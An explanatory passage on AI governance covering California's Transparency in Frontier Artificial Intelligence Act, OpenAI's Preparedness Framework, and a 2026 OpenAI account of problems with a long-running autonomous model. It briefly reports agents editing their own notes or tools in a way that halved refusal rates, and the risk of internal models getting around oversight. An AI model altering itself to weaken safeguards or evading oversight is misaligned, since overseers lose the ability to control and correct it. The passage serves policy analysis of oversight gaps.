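California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how they manage the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require a regulator to approve changes to a model. An agent's edits to its own notes or tools would probably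 not count as a substantial modification of the model, even though such edits halved the refusal rate in one of Shao and colleagues' experiments.

Company frameworks have mostly used capability to decide which changes need review. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered major agents used only inside the company, and small updates that made a model much more capable than expected. An update that made a model less safe without making it more capable could fall outside those criteria.

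In 2026, OpenAI described problems with a model that works on its own for long periods. Before restoring limited access, the company built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so operators also need to monitor closely and be able to pause or roll back.
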